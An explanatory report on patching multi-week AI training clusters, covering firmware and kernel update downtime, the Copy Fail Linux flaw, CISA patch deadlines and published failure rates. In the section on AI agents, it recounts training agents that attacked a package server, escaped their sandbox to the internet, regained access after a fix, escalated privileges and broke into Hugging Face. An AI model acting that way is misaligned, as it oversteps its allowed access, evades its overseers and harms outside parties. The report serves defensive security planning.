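# Patching AI training clusters during multi-week training runs

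## What has to be updated on a training cluster, and why does that stop the job?

A training cluster is a group of servers used together to train one large AI model. Each server, or node, usually holds eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, along with ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. A fast network joins the nodes, and a program called the scheduler assigns jobs to them. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters, each with 24,000 GPUs in about 3,000 nodes. Runs on clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) last weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between GPUs.

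These nodes run operating systems, drivers and firmware, as other computers do, and researchers and attackers find flaws in all of them. A security fix requires a restart, as it would on an office laptop, but restarting a node removes it from a calculation that needs every node, so the job stops.

### Why one missing node stops the job

In each training step, the GPUs work through their shares of the calculation, exchange results over the network and adjust the model. Nearly all large runs are synchronous, meaning that all GPUs must finish each step together. If a node disappears, the others wait for results that never arrive, and the job hangs or crashes. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) states that one defective piece of hardware can cause the entire job to fail. Smaller clusters have the same weakness. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training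 on 504 GPUs, a single GPU or communication error was enough to interrupt the whole job.

Removing a node to patch it affects a training job in the same way as a node failure, so operators rely on the measures they already use to handle failures. The most basic is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer state (the running figures that guide each adjustment to the model) from which training can resume. Many operators also keep spare healthy nodes to replace those that fail or need maintenance. Some can do a hot swap, which replaces a node without restarting the whole job.

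Two measures describe how well this works. Mean time to failure is the average time a job runs before an unexpected interruption. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which the job makes new progress, so every stop for a patch reduces it.

### What each layer requires

How much an update disrupts a job depends on which layer of software has the flaw. The top layer is a container, which packages the training code with its libraries, including CUDA, which lets programs run on NVIDIA's GPUs. To update this layer, engineers build a new container and restart the job's processes, which stops the job but leaves every machine running. Meta keeps this layer identical on all of a job's nodes but lets the lower layers differ between nodes for a while, because they often take hours to install and configure, or need a reboot.

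The layer below the container is the GPU driver, the operating-system software through which programs use the GPU. Linux will not unload a driver while a program is using it, so the training process has to quit before the operator can reload the driver or reboot. The layers also depend on each other. Meta points out that a new CUDA version may need a new driver on all of the servers. The next layer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, and updating it normally takes a reboot. Live patching changes the code of a running kernel, which avoids the reboot for some flaws.

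Firmware is software stored on a hardware component, which runs it below the operating system. A GPU node has a lot of it. In NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, which covers the company's eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 servers, the component decides what it takes to activate new firmware:

- The management controller, a small separate computer through which operators control the node remotely, needs only a reset of its own.
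- The BIOS (the motherboard's startup code), the PCIe switches and the tray that holds the GPUs need a cold power cycle of the node.
- The motherboard's programmable logic chips, and the "root of trust" chips that check whether firmware is genuine, need a full loss of power, standby power included.

For that full power loss, the operator has to disconnect all the power supplies for five to six minutes, by hand or through a remotely controlled power unit, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for these servers. A DGX H100 has six supplies, so a cluster of 3,000 has 18,000 plugs, too many to unplug by hand. On the newer B300, a command cuts the power instead, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for that model. But the command as NVIDIA gives it also resets the management controller to its factory settings, with "admin" as both user name and password. An operator who forgets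 to set a new password on each node therefore introduces a new vulnerability while patching.

Writing the firmware also takes time. According to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, the motherboard components take about 69 minutes if they update in parallel, and the GPU tray takes about 11 more. Network cards add roughly 30 minutes, which brings a complete update close to two hours before any power cycle. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists shorter times for the B300, with 35 minutes for the motherboard components in parallel and 10 for the GPU tray, though the motherboard takes 1 hour 49 minutes if its components update one after another. Updating a single component can be much quicker, such as the H100's BIOS, which takes eight minutes.

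Under NVIDIA's instructions, a node can't train while it installs new firmware. Operators must first stop all GPU activity, even the command that displays GPU status, because activity can block the GPU firmware update. A heavy workload can also disrupt the process and leave a component unusable. The node is therefore out of service for the whole installation as well as the restart.

Updates to these low layers can include security fixes. The B300 release just mentioned includes security fixes for the BIOS, and NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists some for the GPU tray.

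The table goes from the top of the stack to the bottom. The times are NVIDIA's for the H100 and H200 unless a row lists another system, and they exclude draining, restarting and checking.

| Layer | What puts the update into effect | Time to install |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and CUDA library (container) | Restart of the job's processes | No vendor figure |
| GPU driver | Driver reload with the GPUs idle, or a reboot | Hours in some cases (Meta, on lower layers generally) |
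| Kernel | Reboot | As for the driver |
| Network-card firmware | Restart of the node | About 30 min |
| GPU-tray firmware | Cold power cycle | 11 min |
| BIOS | Cold power cycle | 8 min |
| Motherboard logic chip | Full power loss | 18 min |
| Management controller | Reset of the controller; on GB200 racks, power-off of the whole tray | 25 min; 13 min in NVIDIA's GB200 example |
| NVLink switch tray (GB200 racks) | Power cycle of the switch | About 38 min for all components |

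### Racks that work as one machine

The last two rows involve a newer kind of system, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which is a rack with 72 GPUs. It has 18 compute trays, each a node with four GPUs, and nine switch trays. The switches carry NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which used to end at the edge of the node. In this rack all 72 GPUs form one NVLink domain by default, as NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains, so software can treat them almost as a single very large GPU server. Google Cloud, which rents out such racks, calls the entire rack the new "unit of compute".

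That speeds up training but complicates maintenance, because every GPU has links to every switch tray, so restarting one switch takes links away from all 72 GPUs at once. NVIDIA takes about 38 minutes to update a switch tray's components in sequence, with a power cycle at the end, and tells operators to plan a maintenance window. Its automated procedure allows up to 120 minutes. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* describes these racks as requiring "a coordinated upgrade of all compute and NVLink shelves".

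Updating a compute tray can also stop the job. On an H100 server, patching the management controller ends with a reset of that controller. For a GB200 tray, NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* requires the operator to switch off the processors and GPUs and then cycle the standby power. The operator must do this after each firmware package because the controller has too little memory to hold a second one. The other 68 GPUs in the rack still work, but a job laid out in groups of 72 cannot run on 68. An operator could plan for this by running the job on 64 GPUs per rack and keeping two trays as spares, but that idles a ninth of the GPUs and doesn't help with a switch update.

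So a fix to one component can mean draining a rack, which removes as many GPUs as draining nine ordinary nodes. Google Cloud therefore lets customers with these machines see and start maintenance for a whole NVLink domain, as described in *Manage host events across reservations*. NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays* gives commands for updating compute and switch trays in parallel, so updating a rack's 27 trays does not have to take 27 times as long as updating one.

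### One node through a kernel update

If fixing a newly public kernel flaw requires a reboot, the operator first drains the node, which means giving it no new work and waiting for, moving or stopping its current work. When jobs are short, the operator can let them finish. But if the current work is a training run with three weeks left, waiting leaves the flaw open for three weeks. To patch sooner, the operator has to stop the run at a checkpoint or give the node's share of the work to a spare.

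Operators then install the new kernel and a matching GPU driver. They can often do this before the drain, since the old kernel keeps running until the reboot. After the reboot, the node loads its drivers, brings up its network links and reconnects to storage.

An updated node is not ready to rejoin the job until it has been checked. NVIDIA's cluster-management software, Mission Control, compares a node's kernel, operating system, BIOS and GPU firmware with the versions the operator expects. It can also test computation, communication between GPUs and language-model work. These checks are reasonable because a badly updated node can stop the job again later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes firmware mismatch among the causes of failures during the model's training. A node that comes back slow may be worse than one that fails outright, because it holds up every other node at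 every step, and *MCCL* describes such degraded hardware as harder to detect than a crash.

Once a node passes validation, the scheduler can assign it work again. In NVIDIA's repair procedure, a node that fails stays out of production.

Labs that rent their GPUs leave part of this work to the cloud provider, but the maintenance still stops the job. Google shuts down GPU machines for host maintenance, according to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*. For most of its large GPU machines, it aims to leave at least 90 days between scheduled events and gives 90 days' notice. For emergency repairs, it gives a few hours' notice, or seven days' if the customer has turned on emergency notifications.

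### From one node to the fleet

An operator can repeat this procedure in two ways. A stop-everything update halts all jobs and updates every node at once. A rolling update updates a few nodes at a time while the rest keep working. The nodes taken out of service together are called the maintenance domain. A larger domain means fewer interruptions but more idle capacity during each one.

Security fixes are only one part of the maintenance that the nodes need. In 2024 Meta counted more than 30 maintenance operations and 50 different components to update on its training fleet, plus three kinds of host verification. Together they produced thousands of disruptive tasks on AI hosts every day. Meta did not say how many of those were security fixes. It judged that updating a whole cluster in one window at that volume would be risky and operationally infeasible, so it takes small groups of servers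 out of service in turn, using what it calls maintenance trains. Many updates are in progress at any moment.

The pause in training is therefore a poor guide to how long a cluster stays exposed. A job might lose only minutes to a restart while hundreds of other nodes wait days for their turn. The more important measure for security is patch latency, the time from a flaw's publication until the fix runs on every affected node. When latency is long, operators can reduce the danger with a mitigation, which blocks the attack until the fix is in place, for example by disabling the vulnerable feature.

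## How soon after a flaw is published does a training cluster need the fix?

How soon a cluster needs a fix depends on how soon attackers start using the flaw. Attackers began using Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw published in April 2026, within two days of its publication. The evidence from 2026 supports a deadline of about three days for nodes that several customers share or that run AI agents, and about two weeks for well-isolated nodes that run only a lab's own training code.

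### The Copy Fail timeline

Copy Fail, listed as CVE-2026-31431 in the public catalog of software flaws, lets any program running under an ordinary user account on a Linux machine gain the powers of root, the account that can read and change everything on the machine. The security company Theori found the flaw with its AI tool, Xint Code. According to Xint's disclosure page, *Copy Fail*, the same 732-byte script works on essentially every mainstream version of Linux with a kernel built between 2017 and the fix.

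The flaw also lets an attacker in one container take over the whole node, including everyone else's containers, because all the containers on a node share one kernel. On a training node, root would give the attacker access to the part of the model in that node's memory and any checkpoints the node can read. But to use Copy Fail, the attacker must already be running code on the node, for example through a stolen password or a malicious software package.

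| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel's security team | −37 |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main kernel | −28 |
| 22 April | The flaw's catalog entry appears | −7 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw with a working exploit | 0 |
| 1 May | The US government lists the flaw as under attack | 2 |
| 15 May | Deadline for US federal agencies to fix it | 16 |

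Webhosting.today gives the dates of the report, the fix and the publication. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said in an online exchange with joshbressers that Theori's account of what it sent the security team, and when, seems correct. The catalog date comes from SIRP's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), and UW–Madison's *Copy Fail Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) also gives 29 April as the publication date.

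The fix was therefore public for four weeks before the announcement, but operators had little reason to notice it. The security analyst Will Dormann, posting as wdormann, wrote that Theori appeared to have told only the kernel developers, not the companies and projects that package Linux for users. The kernel developers assign a catalog number to almost every bug they fix, so this one was easy to miss. The developers did know it was exploitable. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Theori's chief executive, Brian Pak, as saying that the company gave them a fully working exploit with its report and learned only later that such details don't automatically reach Linux distributors. Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026) in the same mailing-list thread, defended the process, arguing that nothing distinguished this flaw from others until Theori published its exploit.

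Attackers can read kernel changes, and a fix shows where the flaw was, so a skilled attacker could have worked out Copy Fail from its fix in early April. Most operators first had reason to act when the flaw was published on 29 April, and some of them had no patch to install yet. OSG's *IMPORTANT Linux Kernel Copy Fail LPE Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory issued the next day to a network of research-computing sites, included instructions for sites that had no patch available.

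### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

On 1 May, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are already using. Coopersmith (2026) noted the addition that day in *CVE-2026-31431*. CyberInsider reports that attacks were under way one day after the flaw was published. Attackers were quick because Theori's script was public and worked without changes.

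Sometimes operators have no time to patch before attacks begin. Webhosting.today reported that on 28 April, hosting companies around the world took their control panels offline because of a flaw in cPanel, software for managing web servers, while attackers were exploiting it. Attackers can act this fast, but Copy Fail and the cPanel flaw were both emergencies, so they don't show how fast attackers usually act.

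Most organizations patch far more slowly than this. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

AI has made it quicker to find flaws. According to Theori (2026), the AI tool Xint Code found Copy Fail after about an hour of scanning, though people had missed it for nine years. If one company's tool can find a flaw, an attacker's tool may find it too, before anyone publishes it. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has made this argument, calling bugs that AI detects "pretty much by definition not secret". *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an investigation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes him and adds that a catalog number takes at least a week to come out,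 which gives attackers plenty of time.

AI also helps turn a published flaw into a working attack. The SemiAnalysis team used AI models and public descriptions of known flaws to build demonstration attacks on rented GPU clusters, including one built in an afternoon. The best commercial models refused much of the work, so the team wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of these, DeepSeek V4, refused less often than the others but sometimes produced attacks that didn't work. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports a similar view from the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency. The agency said that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the discoveries of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, and that it is no longer safe to assume attackers are many months behind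 the frontier.

The effect is harder to find in aggregate statistics. Nanos and colleagues counted the flaws published each quarter in the NVIDIA driver, CUDA, and three other programs common on GPU clusters, and found no surge, though they had expected one. The Linux kernel had a record month in August 2026 but an ordinary one in June. They found a significant increase among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos to secure their software. But all of these figures count reported flaws, so they are weak evidence about how soon attackers use each one, which is what matters for a patching deadline.

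### Official deadlines

CISA (2026) issued new patching rules for federal agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June and gave AI as one reason that defenders may have less time. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can reliably automate the attack from finding a target to breaking in, and whether the flaw gives them total or partial control. The table shows the deadlines that CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives for flaws that allow total control, such as Copy Fail.

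| Machine and flaw | No known attacks | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, attack hard to automate | Next scheduled major upgrade | 14 days |
| Not exposed, attack easy to automate | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Exposed, attack hard to automate | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Exposed, attack easy to automate | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

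A training node normally belongs in the first row for a flaw like Copy Fail. Outsiders can't reach the node, and an attacker has to get onto it some other way first, which makes the attack hard to automate. On 29 April these rules would have let the operator wait for the next major upgrade. Two days later, once CISA had listed the flaw, the operator would have had 14 days, which matches the 15 May deadline CISA actually set under its older rules. In August 2026 CISA also gave two weeks for another flaw that only someone already on the machine could use, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

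A lab following these rules can't always put off kernel fixes until a run ends. A flaw with no deadline when a six-week run starts could get one mid-run, leaving the lab two weeks to patch every node. The lab would have only three days to patch any login nodes that outsiders can reach over the internet.

The directive doesn't bind AI companies, though CISA "strongly encourages" others to adopt similar rules, according to Inside Privacy. Federal agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organization should follow. But CISA expects the shortest deadline, three days, to apply rarely. When it tried the rules at one large agency, 1% of cases had that deadline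 and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable.

Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) lists the update deadlines set by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as five days for services on the internet and 14 days for internal or air-gapped systems (those with no connection to outside networks). Even a fully disconnected cluster therefore has only two weeks, whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. In a later version of the guidance, the NCSC tells organizations to install updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically, according to SQ Magazine. In May 2026, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse warned of a coming surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. A surge would interrupt each training run more often, even if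 the deadlines stayed the same.

Some organizations set shorter deadlines for particular flaws. The University of Wisconsin–Madison told its Linux administrators to install available Copy Fail patches within three days, starting with shared machines and anything that runs code automatically.

### Can isolation replace patching?

One view is that a cluster holding valuable model weights must get the fix within days. Attackers will put a lot of effort into stealing weights, and once they have any foothold on a node, they need only one local flaw to control it. The opposing view is that a cluster can wait if it runs only trusted code and has no internet access. Attackers then can't reach most flaws, while every update takes time away from training and may introduce new faults.

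Xint's advice on Copy Fail gives some support to waiting. Xint puts shared machines, container clusters and systems that run users' code in its highest priority group, but rates a server that only one team can use as medium. It chose medium rather than a lower rating because an attacker could combine the flaw with stolen credentials or a flaw in a web service.

The underlying disagreement is whether hostile code can get onto the cluster. Isolation doesn't stop an insider, who already has an account. How much Copy Fail would help that person depends on what the account can do. A researcher who can already read the full weights doesn't need root to copy them, although root could help hide the theft. An employee who can run small jobs but can't open the weights would gain much more from root. The flaw is therefore most dangerous on clusters where many people have accounts but few have access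 to the weights.

The same goes for stolen credentials, since the thief starts with whatever access the owner had, which is sometimes full control. On one rented cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that a single key belonging to the cloud provider gave root access to every node. Anyone who stole that key would not have needed a kernel flaw, so patching the kernel would not have stopped them.

Running only trusted code also protects a cluster less than it might seem, because trusted programs read untrusted files. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by uploading datasets with malicious description files. Hugging Face's own software processed the files and ran the code hidden in them. Training clusters also read large amounts of outside data. A lab can reduce this risk by preparing the data on separate machines, but then those machines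 need fast patching.

### Shared clusters and GPU clouds

Waiting to patch is hardest to justify when several customers share the hardware, because untrusted code from another customer may be running on the same node.

SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026 and found outdated software on many of them. On one cluster, everything the testers checked was more than two years out of date. Another provider failed all four checks in one comparison, with old versions of CUDA, two container programs and network-card firmware. Large providers had outdated software too. Microsoft's Azure passed some checks but ran an NVIDIA driver below the minimum safe version in one test environment.

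Some of these old flaws could still be exploited. The team attacked NVIDIA's container software through a flaw that had been public since 2025, and at several providers the attack broke out of the container and gained root on the virtual machine around it. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and several can run on one server.) The team didn't try to break out of the virtual machine. The virtual machine limited the damage from the missing patch, which is a point in favor of isolation.

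In other cases the isolation was faulty. On one cluster, a misconfigured network let the testers list 532 machines and connections, some belonging to other customers. On another, which the provider said it had not finished setting up, they could see 80 nodes when they should have seen four. An operator who postpones a patch because the network is isolated should therefore test the isolation first.

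Only a handful of the providers had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. The rest mostly patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. A provider that patched monthly could miss the 14-day deadline for Copy Fail by more than two weeks, even if every update went smoothly.

The largest training runs are probably better protected than these results suggest. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs rent whole physical machines and generally give the cloud provider only read access to the lab's systems. Renting whole machines keeps other customers off them during the rental, but tampering by a previous customer can survive on some NVIDIA network cards. These cards contain a small computer with its own operating system. Reinstalling the node's software doesn't change that operating system, so the provider must also reinstall the card's software to remove the tampering.

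A breach in South Korea shows that attackers target GPU software. NHN Cloud, which runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an intruder had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container there. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (Lee Jun-young, Herald Business, 2026) dates the first attempt to 29 November. Some customers' virtual servers then communicated with outside addresses, though NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data. The company also found malicious code on some hypervisors, the programs that run and separate virtual machines, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. NHN Cloud hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors.

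It also hasn't named the flaw or the driver version, so it's unclear whether this was a patching failure or whether no fix existed before the attack, in which case only other barriers could have stopped the intruder. Still, the breach is evidence against patching the kernel quickly while leaving the GPU driver unpatched until the run ends.

### AI agents on the cluster

A lab's own AI agents may be the strongest reason to doubt that an isolated cluster can wait for a fix. Labs train agents by having them write and run code, often in sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to contain them. The lab has chosen to run the agent, but it hasn't reviewed the code the agent will write.

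In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training used a Linux kernel flaw, which OpenAI described as public and recent, to help gain higher privileges on its systems. Nanos and colleagues reconstruct the events from accounts published by OpenAI and Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in training that had no internet access attacked the server that supplied software packages to its sandbox. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through that server. OpenAI discovered the activity on 4 July, patched the server and restarted training. Four days later the agents were communicating through the server again, and they went on to gain the higher privileges. OpenAI detected this on 19 July. The same agents also broke into Hugging Face.

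OpenAI hasn't named the kernel flaw. Nanos and colleagues guess that it was Fragnesia, published on 23 May. If they are right, the flaw had been public for more than six weeks when the agents used it, and patching within 14 days would have closed it in time. The case also weakens the argument from isolation, because these agents started without internet access and gained it through a service the lab had provided for convenience.

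For nodes that run agents, the second row of CISA's table is therefore a better guide than the first. An agent is already on the machine, so the hardest step to automate is already done. Once a flaw like Copy Fail is known to be under attack, that row sets a three-day deadline for the fix and requires a check for intruders. Waiting for CISA to list the flaw would be a mistake, because the list covers flaws that attackers have used elsewhere, and a lab's own agents could be the first to try one. Even three days is too long to leave a node open when a working exploit comes out with the announcement, so the operator also needs a mitigation on the first day. For Copy Fail, OSG advised disabling the vulnerable kernel feature if no patch was available, and considering limits on users' logins and batch jobs until the machines were safe. A lab could likewise pause its agents' jobs while training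 that runs only reviewed code continues on other nodes.

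## How often do large training runs stop anyway?

Large training runs already stop often, mostly because hardware fails. Published records for jobs on 6,000 to 32,000 GPUs show a stop every 2.6 to 12 hours on average, and operators have automated most of the restarts. A two-week deadline for security fixes would force a lab to interrupt many of its runs, but these few extra stops would add little to the total. The harder problem is that a patch has to reach every node, while a failure usually takes out only one.

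### What operators have reported

In the best-known record, from 2024, Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. The run was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average, with 47 of the interruptions planned and 419 unexpected. The job still made progress more than 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Other sources quote this record inconsistently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but that figure counts every stop, including the planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to one every four hours. Lockwood's online notes on supercomputer reliability give 2.5 hours between interruptions, which would fit if he counted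 only the 90% of the time when the job was making progress.

Meta also has two older research clusters, with about 24,000 GPUs between them. A 1,024-GPU job there failed every 7.9 hours on average.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published two sets of counts. The first records about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. That is only about seven incidents per 100 jobs, so most of the jobs must have been small or short, and the total is a poor guide to large runs. The second set covers two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, had 175 incidents in three months. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them at a time, had 125 in one month. Wan and colleagues list the incidents in these two jobs by the mechanism that resolved them, so the counts may leave out some simple restarts.

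A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, February 2026), reports 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. It doesn't give the period, but at that rate it would be about ten weeks. The newest record, the *Beam Model Technical Report* from the AI company Reflection, lists 103 recoveries in a 21.9-day run.

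The table puts these records on a common scale. Its rates count eight GPUs as one server, and several figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Job | GPUs | Period | Stops counted | Average time between stops | Stops per 1,000 servers a day | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 unexpected | 3.1 hours | 3.8 | Over 90% |
| Meta research clusters | 1,024 | Average over many jobs | Job failures | 7.9 hours | 24 | Not given |
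| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 incidents | 12 hours | 1.6 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 1 month | 125 incidents | 6 hours | 3.5 | Lower than the dense model |
| Cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 55 days | 17 failures | 3.2 days | 4.9 | Not given |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | About 10 weeks | 678 unexpected | 2.6 hours | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 5.1 hours | 6.1 | 77% |

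The rates are only roughly comparable, because ByteDance's "incidents" can include code changes by engineers, while Meta's figures in the table leave out planned stops. Meta's average for one of its research clusters was about 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, far below the 24 implied by the 1,024-GPU jobs, so the two figures probably count different sets of failures.

Some of the remaining spread comes from the age of the cluster. Beam's effective training time was 77% over the whole run but 92.3% in the last fifth of its steps. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced hardware, describes a similar improvement. The longest any job ran before failing on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July, as the team automated fault detection and isolation.

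Software also affects how often a run stops. ByteDance's two jobs used the same number of GPUs, but the mixture-of-experts job stopped about twice as often. Wan and colleagues attribute its extra rollbacks and restarts to the many custom optimizations it needed.

### What causes the stops

Ordinary servers fail much less often than GPU servers. Lockwood describes a three-day calculation in 2018 that used about 19,000 nodes of Trinity, a US government supercomputer without GPUs, and had six hardware failures. That is about 0.1 failures per 1,000 nodes per day, less than a tenth of the rate in Meta's 2026 job. Three days is a short sample, but the difference is too large to be mostly luck.

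GPUs account for much of the difference. In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected stops, and GPU high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. By the 2026 job, Meta had cut the stops caused by faulty GPU computation to 50 of 678, partly by aggressively removing GPUs that malfunctioned. Memory was the largest cause in that job, at 155 stops, followed by devices on the PCIe bus, which connects components inside a server, at 122.

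Some of these stops came from software that an update could fix. Salpekar and colleagues trace a growing number of disk failures to a firmware bug that left the disks unable to accept new data. The operating-system kernel caused another 39 stops, which rebooting the affected servers usually resolved. So delaying every update until the end of a run can cause interruptions.

At ByteDance, CUDA errors were the most common incident across jobs of all sizes, at 36%. The second most common, at 17%, was engineers stopping jobs to change code or data, which happened 9,582 times. In the one-month mixture-of-experts job, such changes made up a quarter of all incidents. ByteDance evidently considers better training code worth a restart, and a lab could make the same judgment about a security fix.

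### How many stops are for maintenance?

Maintenance caused up to 17% of the stops in the Llama 3 run (79 of 466). That figure includes the 47 planned stops and 32 that Meta classed as unplanned host maintenance.

The share due to software updates was probably smaller. The planned stops included firmware upgrades and changes to the job's configuration and dataset. Meta grouped unplanned host maintenance with suspected hardware problems, so many of those 32 stops may have been for repairs. None of these records has a separate count of security fixes.

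These counts appear to conflict with Meta's statement, quoted by Lockwood, that automated maintenance during the same run, such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, caused "at least one training interruption daily". The 47 planned stops in 54 days average slightly less than one a day. Adding the 32 unplanned stops brings the average to about 1.5, so the statement is true as an average if Meta meant both kinds. Meta may also have been describing the whole run, of which the 54 days were only a part.

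A roughly daily stop fits how Meta maintains its fleet. Meta (2024) says its maintenance trains reach every server within a guaranteed time. A job that fills most of a cluster will often include servers due for maintenance, though Meta lets jobs avoid the interruption where possible.

In the 2026 job, host maintenance caused 42 of the 678 unexpected stops, or 6.2%. The rate of these stops per server was about half the rate for unplanned host maintenance in the Llama 3 run. Salpekar and colleagues don't report the number of planned stops, so maintenance could have caused a larger share of all stops.

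### Why larger jobs stop more often

A job's mean time to failure is inversely proportional to the number of servers it uses. If each server fails independently at a constant average rate of λ times a day, the chance that one server lasts t days without failing is e^(−λt). A synchronous job keeps running only if all N of its servers do, so its chance of lasting t days is the product of their N chances, e^(−Nλt). The job therefore fails N times as often as a single server, and its mean time to failure is 1/(Nλ) days.

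With Meta's 2026 rate, λ is 0.0023, so a single server would run for about 435 days between failures, and a job on 4,000 servers would run for 2.6 hours.

*MCCL* cites an estimate based on the same arithmetic. If each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes. The five-year lifetime is only an illustration, and real links seem to last much longer. That lifetime would imply about 18 link failures a day on 32,000 GPUs, but switches and cables caused 36 stops in the whole of Meta's 2026 job.

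The formula's assumptions are only partly true. Failures seem to be mostly independent, since Wan and colleagues say that they usually hit single nodes and very rarely several at once. But some servers are much less reliable than others. In *From Detection to Recovery*, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a node out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of their stops from numerical errors to seven servers. The job's failure rate is the sum of the servers' individual rates, so removing a few bad servers can lower it a lot.

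A larger job doesn't always stop proportionally more often. Meta's 2026 job was about twice the size of the Llama 3 run, which should have halved the time between unexpected stops. The time fell only from 3.1 hours to 2.6 because the failure rate per server had dropped by about 40%.

### A failure every 18 minutes?

Salpekar and colleagues also say that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, but their own data from 32,000 GPUs suggest a failure about every 50 minutes. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers, which would have about 29 failures a day at a daily rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers. A failure every 18 minutes would require a daily rate of 6.4 per 1,000 servers, nearly three times as high.

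The paper doesn't explain the gap. It presents the 18 minutes first as an estimate from the team's studies and later as a finding from its production data. The gap may exist because the team used an older failure rate. Meta measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day on one of its research clusters, which would produce a failure every 18 minutes at this scale.

If the figure is a measurement, the larger cluster may have been less reliable. It was presumably newer, and its network spanned several buildings, which adds equipment that can fail. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an outside estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which falls between the two.

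The case for new training methods depends heavily on which failure rate is used. If each failure wastes ten minutes, a job that fails every 18 minutes makes progress 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues use that result to argue for a method that keeps most of the job running through a failure. Without that method, a job that fails every 50 minutes would make progress 80% of the time. For a lab planning its patches, 50 minutes is a reasonable estimate for a mature cluster and 18 minutes a cautious one for a new cluster.

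### What this means for patching

A run that can recover from a stop every few hours can also recover from planned stops. The Llama 3 run stopped about nine times a day, so one extra stop a week for security fixes would have raised the number of stops by less than 2%. A planned stop should also waste less work than a failure, because the operator can save a checkpoint just before it.

ByteDance's training system already holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure and applies them during the recovery. If no failure occurs within a set time, such as 24 hours, it applies them anyway. For urgent fixes, ByteDance stops the job immediately.

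The same approach would work for a security fix to the container, since the job's processes have to restart after a failure anyway. Kernel and firmware updates would turn a short recovery into a much longer outage.

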